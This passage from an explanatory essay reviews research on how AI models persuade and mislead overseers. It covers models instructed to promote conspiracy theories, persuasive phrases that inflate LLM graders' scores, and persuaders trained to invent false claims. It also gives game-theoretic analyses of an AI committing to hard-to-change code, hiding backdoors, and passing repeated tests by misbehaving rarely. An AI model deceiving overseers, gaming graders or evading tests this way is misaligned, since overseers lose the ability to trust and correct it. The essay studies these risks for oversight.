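| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model moved people about as far towards a mostly false set of beliefs as away from it. The instruction reduced how much the model raised belief in conspiracies by roughly two thirds, but made little difference to how much it lowered belief in them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory it was told to promote. Even with the accuracy instruction, the model still raised belief somewhat by making mostly accurate claims that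 emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, much like the selective report described earlier.

A fourth experiment with 1,272 people used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In this experiment, whether the AI followed the instruction to mislead affected belief much more than any listener characteristic the researchers reported.

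Costello and colleagues then pooled all four experiments to see which people were easiest to persuade. For each person they estimated a swing, the difference between the expected belief change if the AI argued for the theory and if it argued against it. The swing averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. More educated people were slightly more resistant, by 1.6 points. Trust in AI mattered more, adding 5.4 points per standard deviation, while frequent users of AI were more resistant by 4.2 points. The researchers report no result for reflectiveness and did not test experts. Because they admitted only people who were unsure about their chosen theory, they would have excluded many who knew the subject well.

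Even the small effect of education is hard to interpret, because the swing combines susceptibility to false arguments with openness to good ones. A person who ignored the AI would have a swing of zero, the most resistant result, but would keep any false beliefs they started with. A good overseer needs to change their mind a lot when the AI is right and very little when it is wrong, and the reported education effect does not separate the two.

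These results weakly favour the view that ability protects against persuasion. In the older studies, less intelligent people were more susceptible, and in the conspiracy experiments, more educated people changed their beliefs slightly less. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among knowledgeable listeners, though they may not have resisted the AI any better than other listeners did. But neither Hackenburg nor Costello and colleagues varied how hard an argument was to follow, so they did not test the part of McGuire's account that predicts greater risk for more able people. An experiment that did so would measure overseers' ability, give them several arguments for the same false conclusion, from a paragraph to a long technical proof, and record who understood each argument and who accepted it. It would also need matching arguments for true conclusions, to distinguish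 good judgement from stubbornness.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones can still protect themselves by giving arguments less weight. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes this defence as declining to believe or act on an argument even though one can't refute it.

The main example is Alexander's youthful reading of Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote pseudohistory about the ancient world. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. Reading other fringe authors finally helped, because their theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so whether a theory felt proven was no guide to the truth in that field. Alexander decided to accept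 what professors of archaeology believe and to stop evaluating the arguments.

Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after someone finds an argument for it convincing:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an argument for a true claim convinces) / (chance that an argument for a false claim convinces).

If true and false claims are equally likely to convince an overseer, the fraction is 1 and being convinced shouldn't change the odds. If true claims convince the overseer 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, the fraction is 9. A claim that started with a 1% chance of being true then has only about an 8% chance, so even a discerning overseer should usually reject a very surprising conclusion that they can't fault.

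The fraction depends on the arguer as well as the listener. An AI that searches for the most convincing case for a false claim raises the denominator and can push the fraction towards 1. Overseers who have learned from ordinary arguments how reliable their judgement is would then trust it too much. In the first conspiracy experiment, the same model moved people about equally far in opposite directions, so their feeling of having learned something was little evidence of which side was right.

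An overseer could deliberately repeat Alexander's discovery by asking for the best case on each side. If both seem conclusive, the overseer should give neither much weight. But the opposing case should come from a different source. In the forum post's example of a politician deceived by an AI, the politician asks for evidence against the AI's claim, and the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

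Alexander suspects that very clever people often lack this defence. People who usually win arguments have no reason to learn, as frequent losers soon do, that losing one proves little. He suggests that this may help explain why so many terrorists were well-educated engineers, because they had never had a bad experience with an argument they couldn't judge. This is speculation, and he doesn't test it. But if he is right, the stronger overseer in the table is less safe than they look, because their yielding of 0.3 may apply only to arguments they can judge. If they yield more than 44% of the time to arguments they can't judge, the hard version is more likely to persuade them than to persuade the middle overseer.

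The danger would be greatest when ability rises faster than experience. Someone who gains the ability to follow advanced arguments over a few months, through enhancement or a new assistant, has had little time to learn how often such arguments are wrong. Training could provide some of that experience by showing overseers persuasive false arguments and then revealing the flaws. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were more resistant to persuasion, which is consistent with experience being protective, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

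Learned helplessness blocks good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 surprising proposals, of which 80 are good and 20 are harmful. The overseer gains 1 point for accepting a good proposal and loses c points for accepting a harmful one. An overseer who accepts everything gets 80 − 20c, and one who refuses everything gets 0, so refusing is better once c exceeds 4. A more discerning overseer who accepts 90% of the good proposals and 40% of the harmful ones gets 72 − 8c, which is better than refusing everything until c reaches 9. Discernment lets an overseer use more of the AI's advice, but if a single harmful proposal could be catastrophic, refusing everything may still be the best policy.

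Refusing to be persuaded can also preserve mistakes the overseer has already made. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have misled them and had another AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This worked because participants were still willing to change their minds. An overseer who becomes sceptical of arguments only after accepting an AI's false claim will reject the correction too. Refusing to be persuaded therefore works best as a defence before the AI has had any influence, and may benefit the AI afterwards.

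Alexander thinks that how widely people should use the defence depends on how well they can judge arguments. Alexander uses it mainly in unfamiliar fields that are notorious for deceptive arguments, but thinks the average uneducated person should distrust arguments much more widely, and that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. Alexander still values the people who never develop the defence, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. In medicine, doctors ignore most exciting new findings until many studies and reviews have confirmed them, and specialised institutions tell them which findings to act on. Overseers could treat surprising claims from an AI the same way, though this would take longer. They would need institutions that judge the claims independently, because an institution that relied on the same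 AI could repeat its mistakes.

### Slightly strange acts and absurd ones

Consistently distrusting an AI is hard when it is usually right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* predicts that people who distrust very capable AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them. The post concludes that, without countermeasures, such AIs could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a longtime adviser on false evidence of disloyalty. According to the post, the AIs probably would not convince people of something absurd, such as 1 + 1 = 3, but they probably would not need to.

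Bayes' rule helps explain where the limit might lie. Suppose that 5% of longtime advisers are secretly disloyal, and that an AI assembles evidence against one of them that seems 20 times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if the adviser is loyal. A politician who takes the evidence at face value would then put the chance of disloyalty at about 51%. Equally strong evidence for a claim with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would raise that chance to only one in 50 million. People can also check arithmetic for themselves, whereas most evidence of disloyalty reaches a busy politician through reports that the AI may have influenced.

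The post supports its prediction with a scenario and historical comparisons, not an experiment. The fourth conspiracy experiment offers a partial test, because participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. The share who would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after Claude Opus 4.6 promoted it and by 8.5 after Grok 4 did. Neither rise was statistically significant, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points, so people seemed more reluctant to endorse a strange belief publicly than to hold it. When the models argued against the theories, the share who would post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points.

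That reluctance may not help much in oversight, where the act an AI argues for is often ordinary. Approving a system that appears to have passed its tests surprises nobody, and refusing may take more courage. Greater ability helps if it lets overseers check more claims as directly as they check arithmetic. It may also make them willing to consider conclusions that others would dismiss as too strange, and some of those will be correct.

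## Whether stronger AI judges are harder to persuade

Researchers can come close to isolating the effect of ability on persuasion when the judges are AI models. They can give identical text to a small and a large model from the same family, or to one model with step-by-step reasoning on and then off, and no judge remembers the previous trial. Experiments on people can't isolate this effect, because nobody can show the same argument to a more able and a less able version of one person. Results from AI judges apply directly to AI overseers, but only by analogy to human ones.

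The comparison is still flawed because larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size, and size is only a rough guide to ability across model families. It also uses a fixed text, whereas a real AI could adapt its message to the judge.

### Wrong answers to exam questions

The simplest support for the view that more capable judges are harder to persuade comes from an experiment in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off, which made ten set-ups in all. Each judge first answered questions from a multiple-choice exam, and the researchers kept only those it got right. Another model then argued for a particular wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often the judge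 switched to it.

Judge models that scored lower on a mathematics test generally switched more often. The persuader's ability mattered much less. Turning on the judge's reasoning mode reduced switching by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the judge could also read the persuader's reasoning.

However, reading that reasoning made judges easier to persuade overall, and much of the effect did not depend on its content. In a follow-up test, the wrong answer won 46.3% of the time without the persuader's reasoning and 65.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with random text of the same length gave 61.6%, and replacing it with the conclusion repeated many times gave 70.9%. Random text would be just as persuasive for a true answer as for a false one, so this effect is manipulation in the sense used here. Content still had some effect, because reasoning borrowed from a different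 model lowered the rate to 32.4%.

### Wrong solutions with persuasive phrases

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion about model size. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics question sets, and 14 models graded the solutions from 0 to 5. The models then graded them again with an added persuasive sentence, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had checked the work or that the judge had given similar solutions high marks. The mathematics was unchanged, so any higher score was a mistake. With seven kinds of sentence and six question sets, there were 42 comparisons for each judge.

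The paper calls GPT-4o the most robust model tested, but also finds it more susceptible than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The first claim is true of the four judges in the main results. The appendix adds ten more, including GPT-4o mini, which did slightly better. The published scores give these totals for five of the judges, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters:

| Judge | Comparisons in which the score rose, out of 42 | Average change over all 42 |
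|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | +3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40 | +1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30 | +1.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | −1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | −0.7% |

When the phrases raised a score, the average increase was 2.0% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-4o mini, so the smaller model was less affected on that measure too. But the phrases lowered both models' scores more often than they raised them, and the models differed by three comparisons, which is weak evidence that greater size made GPT-4o easier to fool.

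Whether the larger Qwen models were harder to persuade depends on the measure. The 14B model's scores rose more often than the 7B model's, but the phrases moved them only half as far. By average change, the three Qwen models became more resistant with size. The LLaMA 3.1 models are better evidence against a protective effect of size, because the 70B version gave inflated scores more often than the 8B version.

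These effects are small compared with the differences in how well the judges graded without persuasion. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.0. The phrase that raised GPT-4o's scores the most moved them from 3.16 to 3.30. Most of GPT-4o's advantage over the older model therefore came from noticing errors, and persuasion reduced that advantage very little.

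When Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to explain its grading, the phrases tended to have more effect, because the model often worked them into its justification. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for models with a built-in reasoning mode. Training a model to reason may protect it where asking for an explanation does not, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that.

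### A possible peak in the middle

Under McGuire's model, judges of middling ability can be the easiest to persuade. In a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) found a similar pattern among four Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played a fictional person and rated its belief in propaganda statements before and after reading another model's argument. Roy measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of beliefs are identical and increases the more they differ.

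When all the arguments came from Qwen models, the 7B model's beliefs changed most and the 14B model's hardly changed. When each model read arguments by a copy of itself, the divergence was 0.14 for the 7B model and 0.01 for the 14B model. Roy suggests that models of intermediate size can follow complex arguments but lack the stable beliefs needed to resist them.

The pattern depends on which model does the persuading. When Roy averaged over all the persuaders, including models from other families, the 1.8B model was more resistant than the 14B model. The measure also counts a model as persuaded if it rejects an argument and moves the other way. Roy tested only one model of each size, so the peak could be a peculiarity of the 7B model.

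*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) shows no clearer trend across six models tested over several rounds of persuasion. The smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, was persuaded almost immediately, but GPT-4o mini resisted better than models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

### One argument or two

An overseer often hears from more than one side, and a judge that ignores a bad argument on its own may behave differently when it has to choose between two. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested judges on single arguments and on opposing pairs, using the same material. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side of 15 real appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Twenty judge set-ups then read one argument from each side and chose a winner.

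The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. They measured persuadability by how far the advocates' win rates departed from 50%. A score of 0.10 means that the more successful advocate in each pairing won 60% of cases on average.

By this measure, model size had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less persuadable than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Qwen3-32B was more persuadable than Qwen3-8B. The least persuadable judge was GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting.

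Two further tests showed why. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they first asked each judge to decide the case with no arguments, then showed it a single argument for the opposite verdict. They ran this second test with and without a reminder of the judge's first decision. The table gives the results for six set-ups:

| Judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Verdict changed when the order changed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument, no reminder | The same, with a reminder |
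|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60.3% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, longer reasoning | 67.0% | 22% | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 69.5% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 61.8% | 31% | 72% | 78% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano look almost equally hard to persuade in the first column, but for different reasons. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 58% of the time when the order of the arguments changed, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. It seemingly couldn't tell which argument was better, and it usually gave in when it saw only one. GPT-5.1 usually kept its verdict against a single opposing argument, but still somewhat favoured the better advocates when it could compare two arguments. Overseers should have that combination,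 which was more common among the large commercial models in these tests.

Reminding Claude Sonnet 4.5 of its first verdict made it five times as likely to abandon that verdict after reading the same argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for helpfulness to agree with the user. A larger model can therefore be very hard to persuade in one conversation and fairly easy to persuade in another that contains the same evidence.

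Human judges disagreed about all of these cases, so a change of verdict is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers also used the advocate's identity as a stand-in for the quality of its argument, but an advocate may win through style as well as substance.

### Persuaders that learn

An AI in training gets repeated feedback from its judge, so it can learn what persuades that particular judge. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes persuaders with 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned to shift the beliefs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model. The Qwen model has more parameters than either persuader, although it uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. When it took a stubborn attitude, training raised the belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one.

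The persuaders improved partly by lying. In one set of tests with the stubborn receiver, they invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The reward depended only on whether the receiver's beliefs moved, so it did not penalize false claims the receiver failed to catch.

Results from another trained persuader give little reason to expect newer judges to be harder to persuade. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the persuader won acceptance 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% from Qwen3-14B and 75% from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. The simulation gave the models being persuaded rules for how to behave, so these rates may partly reflect how each model followed them. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Inter-Agent Influence*, that persuasion raised approvals from recent models acting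 as overseers by about 18 percentage points on average.

Developers also can't infer much about a judge's resistance to persuasion from its skill at persuading others. In *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), frontier models tried to talk one another out of money, and their skills at persuading and resisting were only weakly correlated. This fits the earlier result from Robinson and colleagues that models' performance without advice was a poor guide to their performance when given bad advice.

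### Why the results differ

The experiments on judges of different strength asked them to do different things and counted different responses as persuasion:

| Experiment | Judge's task | What counted as persuasion | Effect of a stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Exam questions with one right answer | Switching to a particular wrong answer | Switched less often |
| Hwang and colleagues | Grading wrong mathematics solutions | Any rise in score | No reliable effect |
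| Roy | Rating propaganda statements in character | Any change in stated belief | Peak at 7B with Qwen persuaders |
| Suttle and Lillis, one argument | Disputed legal cases | Reversing the first verdict | Usually reversed less often |
| Suttle and Lillis, two arguments | Disputed legal cases | Favouring the better advocate | Mixed |

Ability should help most when the judge can work out the answer without relying on the persuader. Zhao and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often on matters of opinion than on exam questions, where they could use what they knew. The mathematics problems also had right answers, but Hwang and colleagues told judges in their main test to reply with only a number, so even a judge able to find the error by working through the solution had little opportunity to do so.

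The choice of measure also matters. Hwang and colleagues count a rise in score from 3.16 to 3.30 as a successful attack, while Zhao and colleagues count only a switch to the wrong answer. When an overseer is deciding whether to approve a single piece of work, such a small rise matters only if the score was already close to the pass mark. It could matter much more in training. If an AI produces two equally bad solutions and adds a persuasive phrase to one, and that phrase reliably earns an extra 0.14 points, training will favour the solution with the phrase every time and the AI will learn to use it. The grading experiment is therefore more relevant to training, and the exam experiment to one-off approvals.

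Tests that use stock phrases can't show whether greater ability brings new weaknesses. A judge needs almost no understanding to fall for a phrase such as "an expert checked this", and a strong judge has an advantage if it can recognise the phrase as irrelevant. A trained persuader can look for weaknesses that stock phrases miss, including any that come with greater ability. But the two experiments with trained persuaders did not compare a range of judges from one family, so they don't show whether larger judges have more of these weaknesses.

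Overall, the results suggest that more capable judges are better at resisting a single misleading argument, at least when they can check the answer or have a well-founded view of their own. The evidence that ability also protects against small shifts in scores is weaker, and there is little evidence about messages designed for a particular judge. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of an argument while keeping its conclusion the same, so they do not show whether strong judges are vulnerable to arguments that weaker ones could not follow.

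### Changing a verdict for good reasons

In Zhao and colleagues' exam experiment, every question started with the judge right and the persuader wrong, so a judge that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The experiment did not test whether judges would accept a correction.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models with arguments for both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of a set of difficult exam questions correctly. After three rounds of arguments for the right answers, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, meaning it corrected 85% of its mistakes. After three rounds of arguments for wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 27.3%, meaning it abandoned 51% of its correct answers.

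Whether GPT-4o should listen therefore depends on how often the persuader is right. If the persuader argues for the right answer on a fraction q of the questions, the model's expected accuracy is

93.5q + 27.3(1 − q) per cent.

If GPT-4o ignored all arguments, its accuracy would stay at 55.9%. Listening to an adviser improves on this only if the adviser is right on more than about 43% of questions. A judge that accepted as many corrections but gave in to fewer wrong arguments could listen to less reliable advisers without losing accuracy.

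Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, studied judges that had already reached a verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better chatbot answer in 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none did. When they argued for the other answer, 49% changed. The most effective challenge was a claim that outside experts disagreed, which reversed 74% of verdicts.

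Many of these changes were for the worse. Where human preferences were available, 68% of the original verdicts agreed with them. The judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that agreed and 54% of those that disagreed. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 that matched human preferences would be reversed and about 17 that didn't would be corrected, so agreement would fall from 68% to about 55%. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were likely to be reversed, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for all of them.

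Both experiments give a rough value for the ratio in Alexander's use of Bayes' rule, which is how often good arguments convince divided by how often bad ones do. The ratio is 85/51, or about 1.7, for GPT-4o on the exam questions and 54/45, or 1.2, for the challenged verdicts. If someone persuades such a judge to change its verdict, that is only weak evidence that the new verdict is better.

Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which they chose the answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges ended up with the recommended answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. The challenges changed some verdicts but didn't move the judges towards the recommended answer overall. This is hard to reconcile with the first version. About half of the new challenges should have opposed the judge's verdict. If those had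 succeeded 49% of the time, as in the first version, and the rest had left the verdict unchanged, the judges would have ended up with the recommended answer about 75% of the time. The 49% figure may therefore overstate how easily an AI could obtain a particular verdict. The headline figures also pool the two models, so they don't show whether the larger one changed its verdict less often.

Disagreement between the two models predicted reversals better than confidence did. In the first version of the test, challenges reversed 43% of verdicts when the models had originally agreed and 75% when they had not. Developers could use disagreement to decide which verdicts need another check, though this would miss cases where both judges make the same mistake.

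Making a judge more stubborn can also teach the AI to use more false information. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, persuaders trained against a neutral receiver used false information at a rate of 0.73 by the hundredth step, compared with nearly 1 for those trained against a stubborn receiver. The stubborn receiver was harder to persuade with honest arguments but still accepted invented evidence, so training pushed the persuader further towards inventing it.

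## When predicting the AI weakens the overseer's position

In all the experiments on persuasion, the judge had something to read. But an AI can influence an overseer who can predict it without sending any message. If the AI expects the overseer to predict its behaviour and respond, it can choose that behaviour for the effect the prediction will have. Being able to predict the AI can therefore weaken the overseer's position, even though the overseer is free to ignore the prediction.

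### Threats that never arrive

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can't influence someone it doesn't reach. Criminals can't intimidate a witness in custody if they have no way of telling the witness what to say. A secret ballot also makes threats useless, because voters can't prove how they voted. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, someone could threaten them into doing so.

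This protection depends on what the threatener believes. Someone who wrongly thinks a threat will get through may make it, see it fail and then have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore thinks soldiers facing a riot should make it obvious that no messages are reaching them, by avoiding eye contact and not reacting to jeers.

Being unable to listen can help in ordinary bargaining too. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on the book, imagines two people who parachute separately into unknown mountains and have to meet. One has deliberately broken their radio so that it can transmit but not receive. That person waits on a hill, and the other, who can hear but can't argue, has to climb for two days to reach them.

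Once training has fixed an AI's behaviour, the overseer's wishes can't change it until the next round of training. An overseer who can predict that behaviour is therefore the one under pressure to adapt.

### A game that the AI wins by being predictable

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, modelled this kind of situation mathematically. Two players choose their actions at the same time, but one can first give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In their "commitment game", the player with this ability would be better off without it.

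To give the game a story, suppose an AI is writing a program, and its overseer must decide whether to use the program as it is or order changes. The AI can make the program easy to change, or write it so that any change breaks it. The overseer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | L: easy to change | R: breaks if changed |
|---|---|---|
| **U: use as it is** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D: order changes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

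The AI wants the overseer to leave its program alone. But whatever the overseer does, the AI gets one more point from choosing L than from choosing R. An overseer who can't predict the AI therefore expects L and orders changes. The overseer then gets 2 points and the AI gets 1.

Now suppose the overseer always simulates the AI first, and doing so doesn't reduce the overseer's payoff. If the AI chooses L, the overseer orders changes and the AI gets 1. If the AI chooses R, the overseer uses the program as it is, because changes would ruin it, and the AI gets 2. So the AI chooses R, and the overseer gets 1 instead of 2 despite predicting correctly and choosing the best reply.

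The AI gains here from *commitment*, which means fixing one's action in advance so that another party who predicts it must take it as given. The AI could have chosen R before the overseer was able to predict it, but an overseer who couldn't see the choice would not have responded to it. The overseer's predictive ability therefore gives the AI a first-mover advantage. The AI doesn't have to plan or be more capable than the overseer to benefit. If R earns 2 and L earns 1 whenever the overseer responds to its predictions, training will reinforce R.

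The AI influences the overseer through the overseer's prediction, which a weaker overseer would not have had. This isn't manipulation as defined earlier, because using the program is the overseer's best option once the AI has chosen R.

The overseer does not necessarily lose if simulation is optional. Kovařík and colleagues show that free simulation leaves the game's original equilibrium in place and adds a second, worse one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the original equilibrium, the AI chooses L and the overseer orders changes without simulating. This equilibrium is fragile because simulating does just as well as ordering changes if the AI chooses L, and better if it chooses R, so an overseer with any doubt about the AI will want to simulate.

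The AI switches from L to R once it thinks the overseer is more likely than not to simulate it. Let b be the probability the AI assigns to being simulated, and suppose that an overseer who doesn't simulate it orders changes. L gives the AI a payoff of 1 either way, while R gives it an expected payoff of 2b, so R is better once b exceeds one half. If the AI chooses R and the overseer has not simulated it, the overseer orders changes and both get nothing, much as when a threat fails to get through. An overseer who wants the benefit of not predicting the AI must therefore also convince the AI that it isn't being predicted.

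The bad equilibrium remains even if simulating slightly lowers the overseer's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.1, the overseer in that equilibrium simulates half the time and otherwise uses the program as it is. The AI chooses R 95% of the time, and the overseer gets 0.95 on average. If simulating instead raises the overseer's payoff, apart from any benefit of the prediction, the good equilibrium disappears completely. A very capable overseer might come close to this case if it couldn't study the AI's work without also learning to predict the AI.

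### When prediction helps, and when both sides lose

Prediction is much safer for the overseer in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues use a number-guessing game as their example. In an equivalent game, an AI hides a backdoor in one of ten files, the overseer has time to inspect only one, and the loser pays the winner one point. Without prediction, the overseer finds the backdoor one time in ten and gets −0.8 points on average. If it can predict the AI's choice without giving up any points, it always finds the backdoor and gets 1. In every zero-sum game, however many points simulation uses up, the simulator does at least as well as it would without simulation, and the other player does no better, because anything the simulator gains by seeing that player's choice is that player's loss.

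In their trust game, both sides gain when one can simulate the other. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it takes the whole $150,000. Bobble would do better by having it defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank and nobody earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do.

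Alice can't simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and she could then save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to have it defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, each side leaves the other indifferent between its options. Let d be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects

- 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it blindly, and
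- 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it and trusts it only if it will cooperate.

Alice does equally well on average by trusting the AI blindly or simulating it when the AI defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 if the AI cooperates. If it defects, Bobble earns $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it, so Bobble is indifferent between the two when Alice trusts blindly one time in six. Alice therefore simulates the AI five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

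If simulation cost only $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. She would still simulate five times in six, because that fraction depends only on Bobble's payoffs. A more capable overseer can therefore benefit from cheaper prediction without predicting more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except in some games with tied payoffs, cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. However, the equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists, so simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation.

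In another game, the ability to simulate leaves both players with nothing. One person proposes a joint business to another. If they go ahead, each gains 100, and the second person protects the money with a four-letter password, which the first can try to guess. A correct guess raises the first person's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10, while a wrong one sends the first to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing would be foolish. But if the first person could easily simulate the second, they would learn the password and steal the money, so the second person turns the proposal down. A company might similarly refuse to let its AI work with an overseer who could extract the company's secrets by simulating the AI.

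The table compares the four games. Simulation is free in all of them except the trust game, where payoffs are in thousands of dollars:

| Game | Predictor's payoff without and with prediction | Other player's payoff without and with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Hidden backdoor | −0.8 → 1 | 0.8 → −1 |
| Trust | 0 → 16.25 | 0 → 25 |
| Password | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

The first three games differ in what the AI would want its overseer to see. In the backdoor game, it would want the overseer to see nothing. In the trust game, it would want the overseer to see it cooperating, which the overseer also wants. In the commitment game, it would want the overseer to see it choose R, an action it would never choose in secret and one that leaves the overseer with worse options. The password game instead goes wrong because the predictor can't be trusted with what it learns.

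An AI can gain at the overseer's expense by committing only if the two have some interests in common and some in conflict. An AI whose goals exactly matched its overseer's would have no reason to commit to anything harmful, and one whose goals were completely opposed would gain nothing from being predictable. Many real systems probably fall in between, as when a working program serves both sides' goals but they differ over how much the overseer should change it.

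The game of Chicken also has these mixed motives. Two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who can see that the other has committed to going straight has to swerve. If the simulator gains from the act of simulating, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears. A threat from an AI can have the same structure even if the overseer has only predicted it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to work out whether simulation is beneficial in an arbitrary game, so there is no general shortcut.

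### If the AI can randomise or recognise a test

The 2023 model assumes that a simulation reveals the AI's exact action, even if the AI chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a simulation reveals only the probabilities. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if the AI cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, and simulation costs $2,000. If the AI cooperates five times in six, she breaks even on average by trusting it ($20,000 × 5/6 − $100,000 × 1/6 = 0). She would still be willing to trust it after simulating, so the AI has no reason to cooperate more often. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she walks away without simulating, as she would if simulation were unavailable.

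Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the AI partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She prefers partial trust once the AI's rate of cooperation falls below about 88%. The AI earns more from her full trust, so it mostly keeps the rate at that level, and when simulation is cheap enough both sides profit. This suggests that an overseer should have options between approval and rejection, such as a limited release. Randomness can even help when the AI has a legitimate secret, because a simulation that reveals only probabilities can't reveal a randomly chosen password.

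Repeated testing also limits what an AI can gain by randomising. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses problems in which developers simulate an agent, possibly many times, and deploy it only if it behaves well every time. If the agent can't tell simulation from reality and misbehaves with probability p each time, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that misbehaves 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 60 tests. The agent's best chance of passing all 60 and then misbehaving in a single real task is only about 0.6%, which it achieves by misbehaving 1 time in 61.

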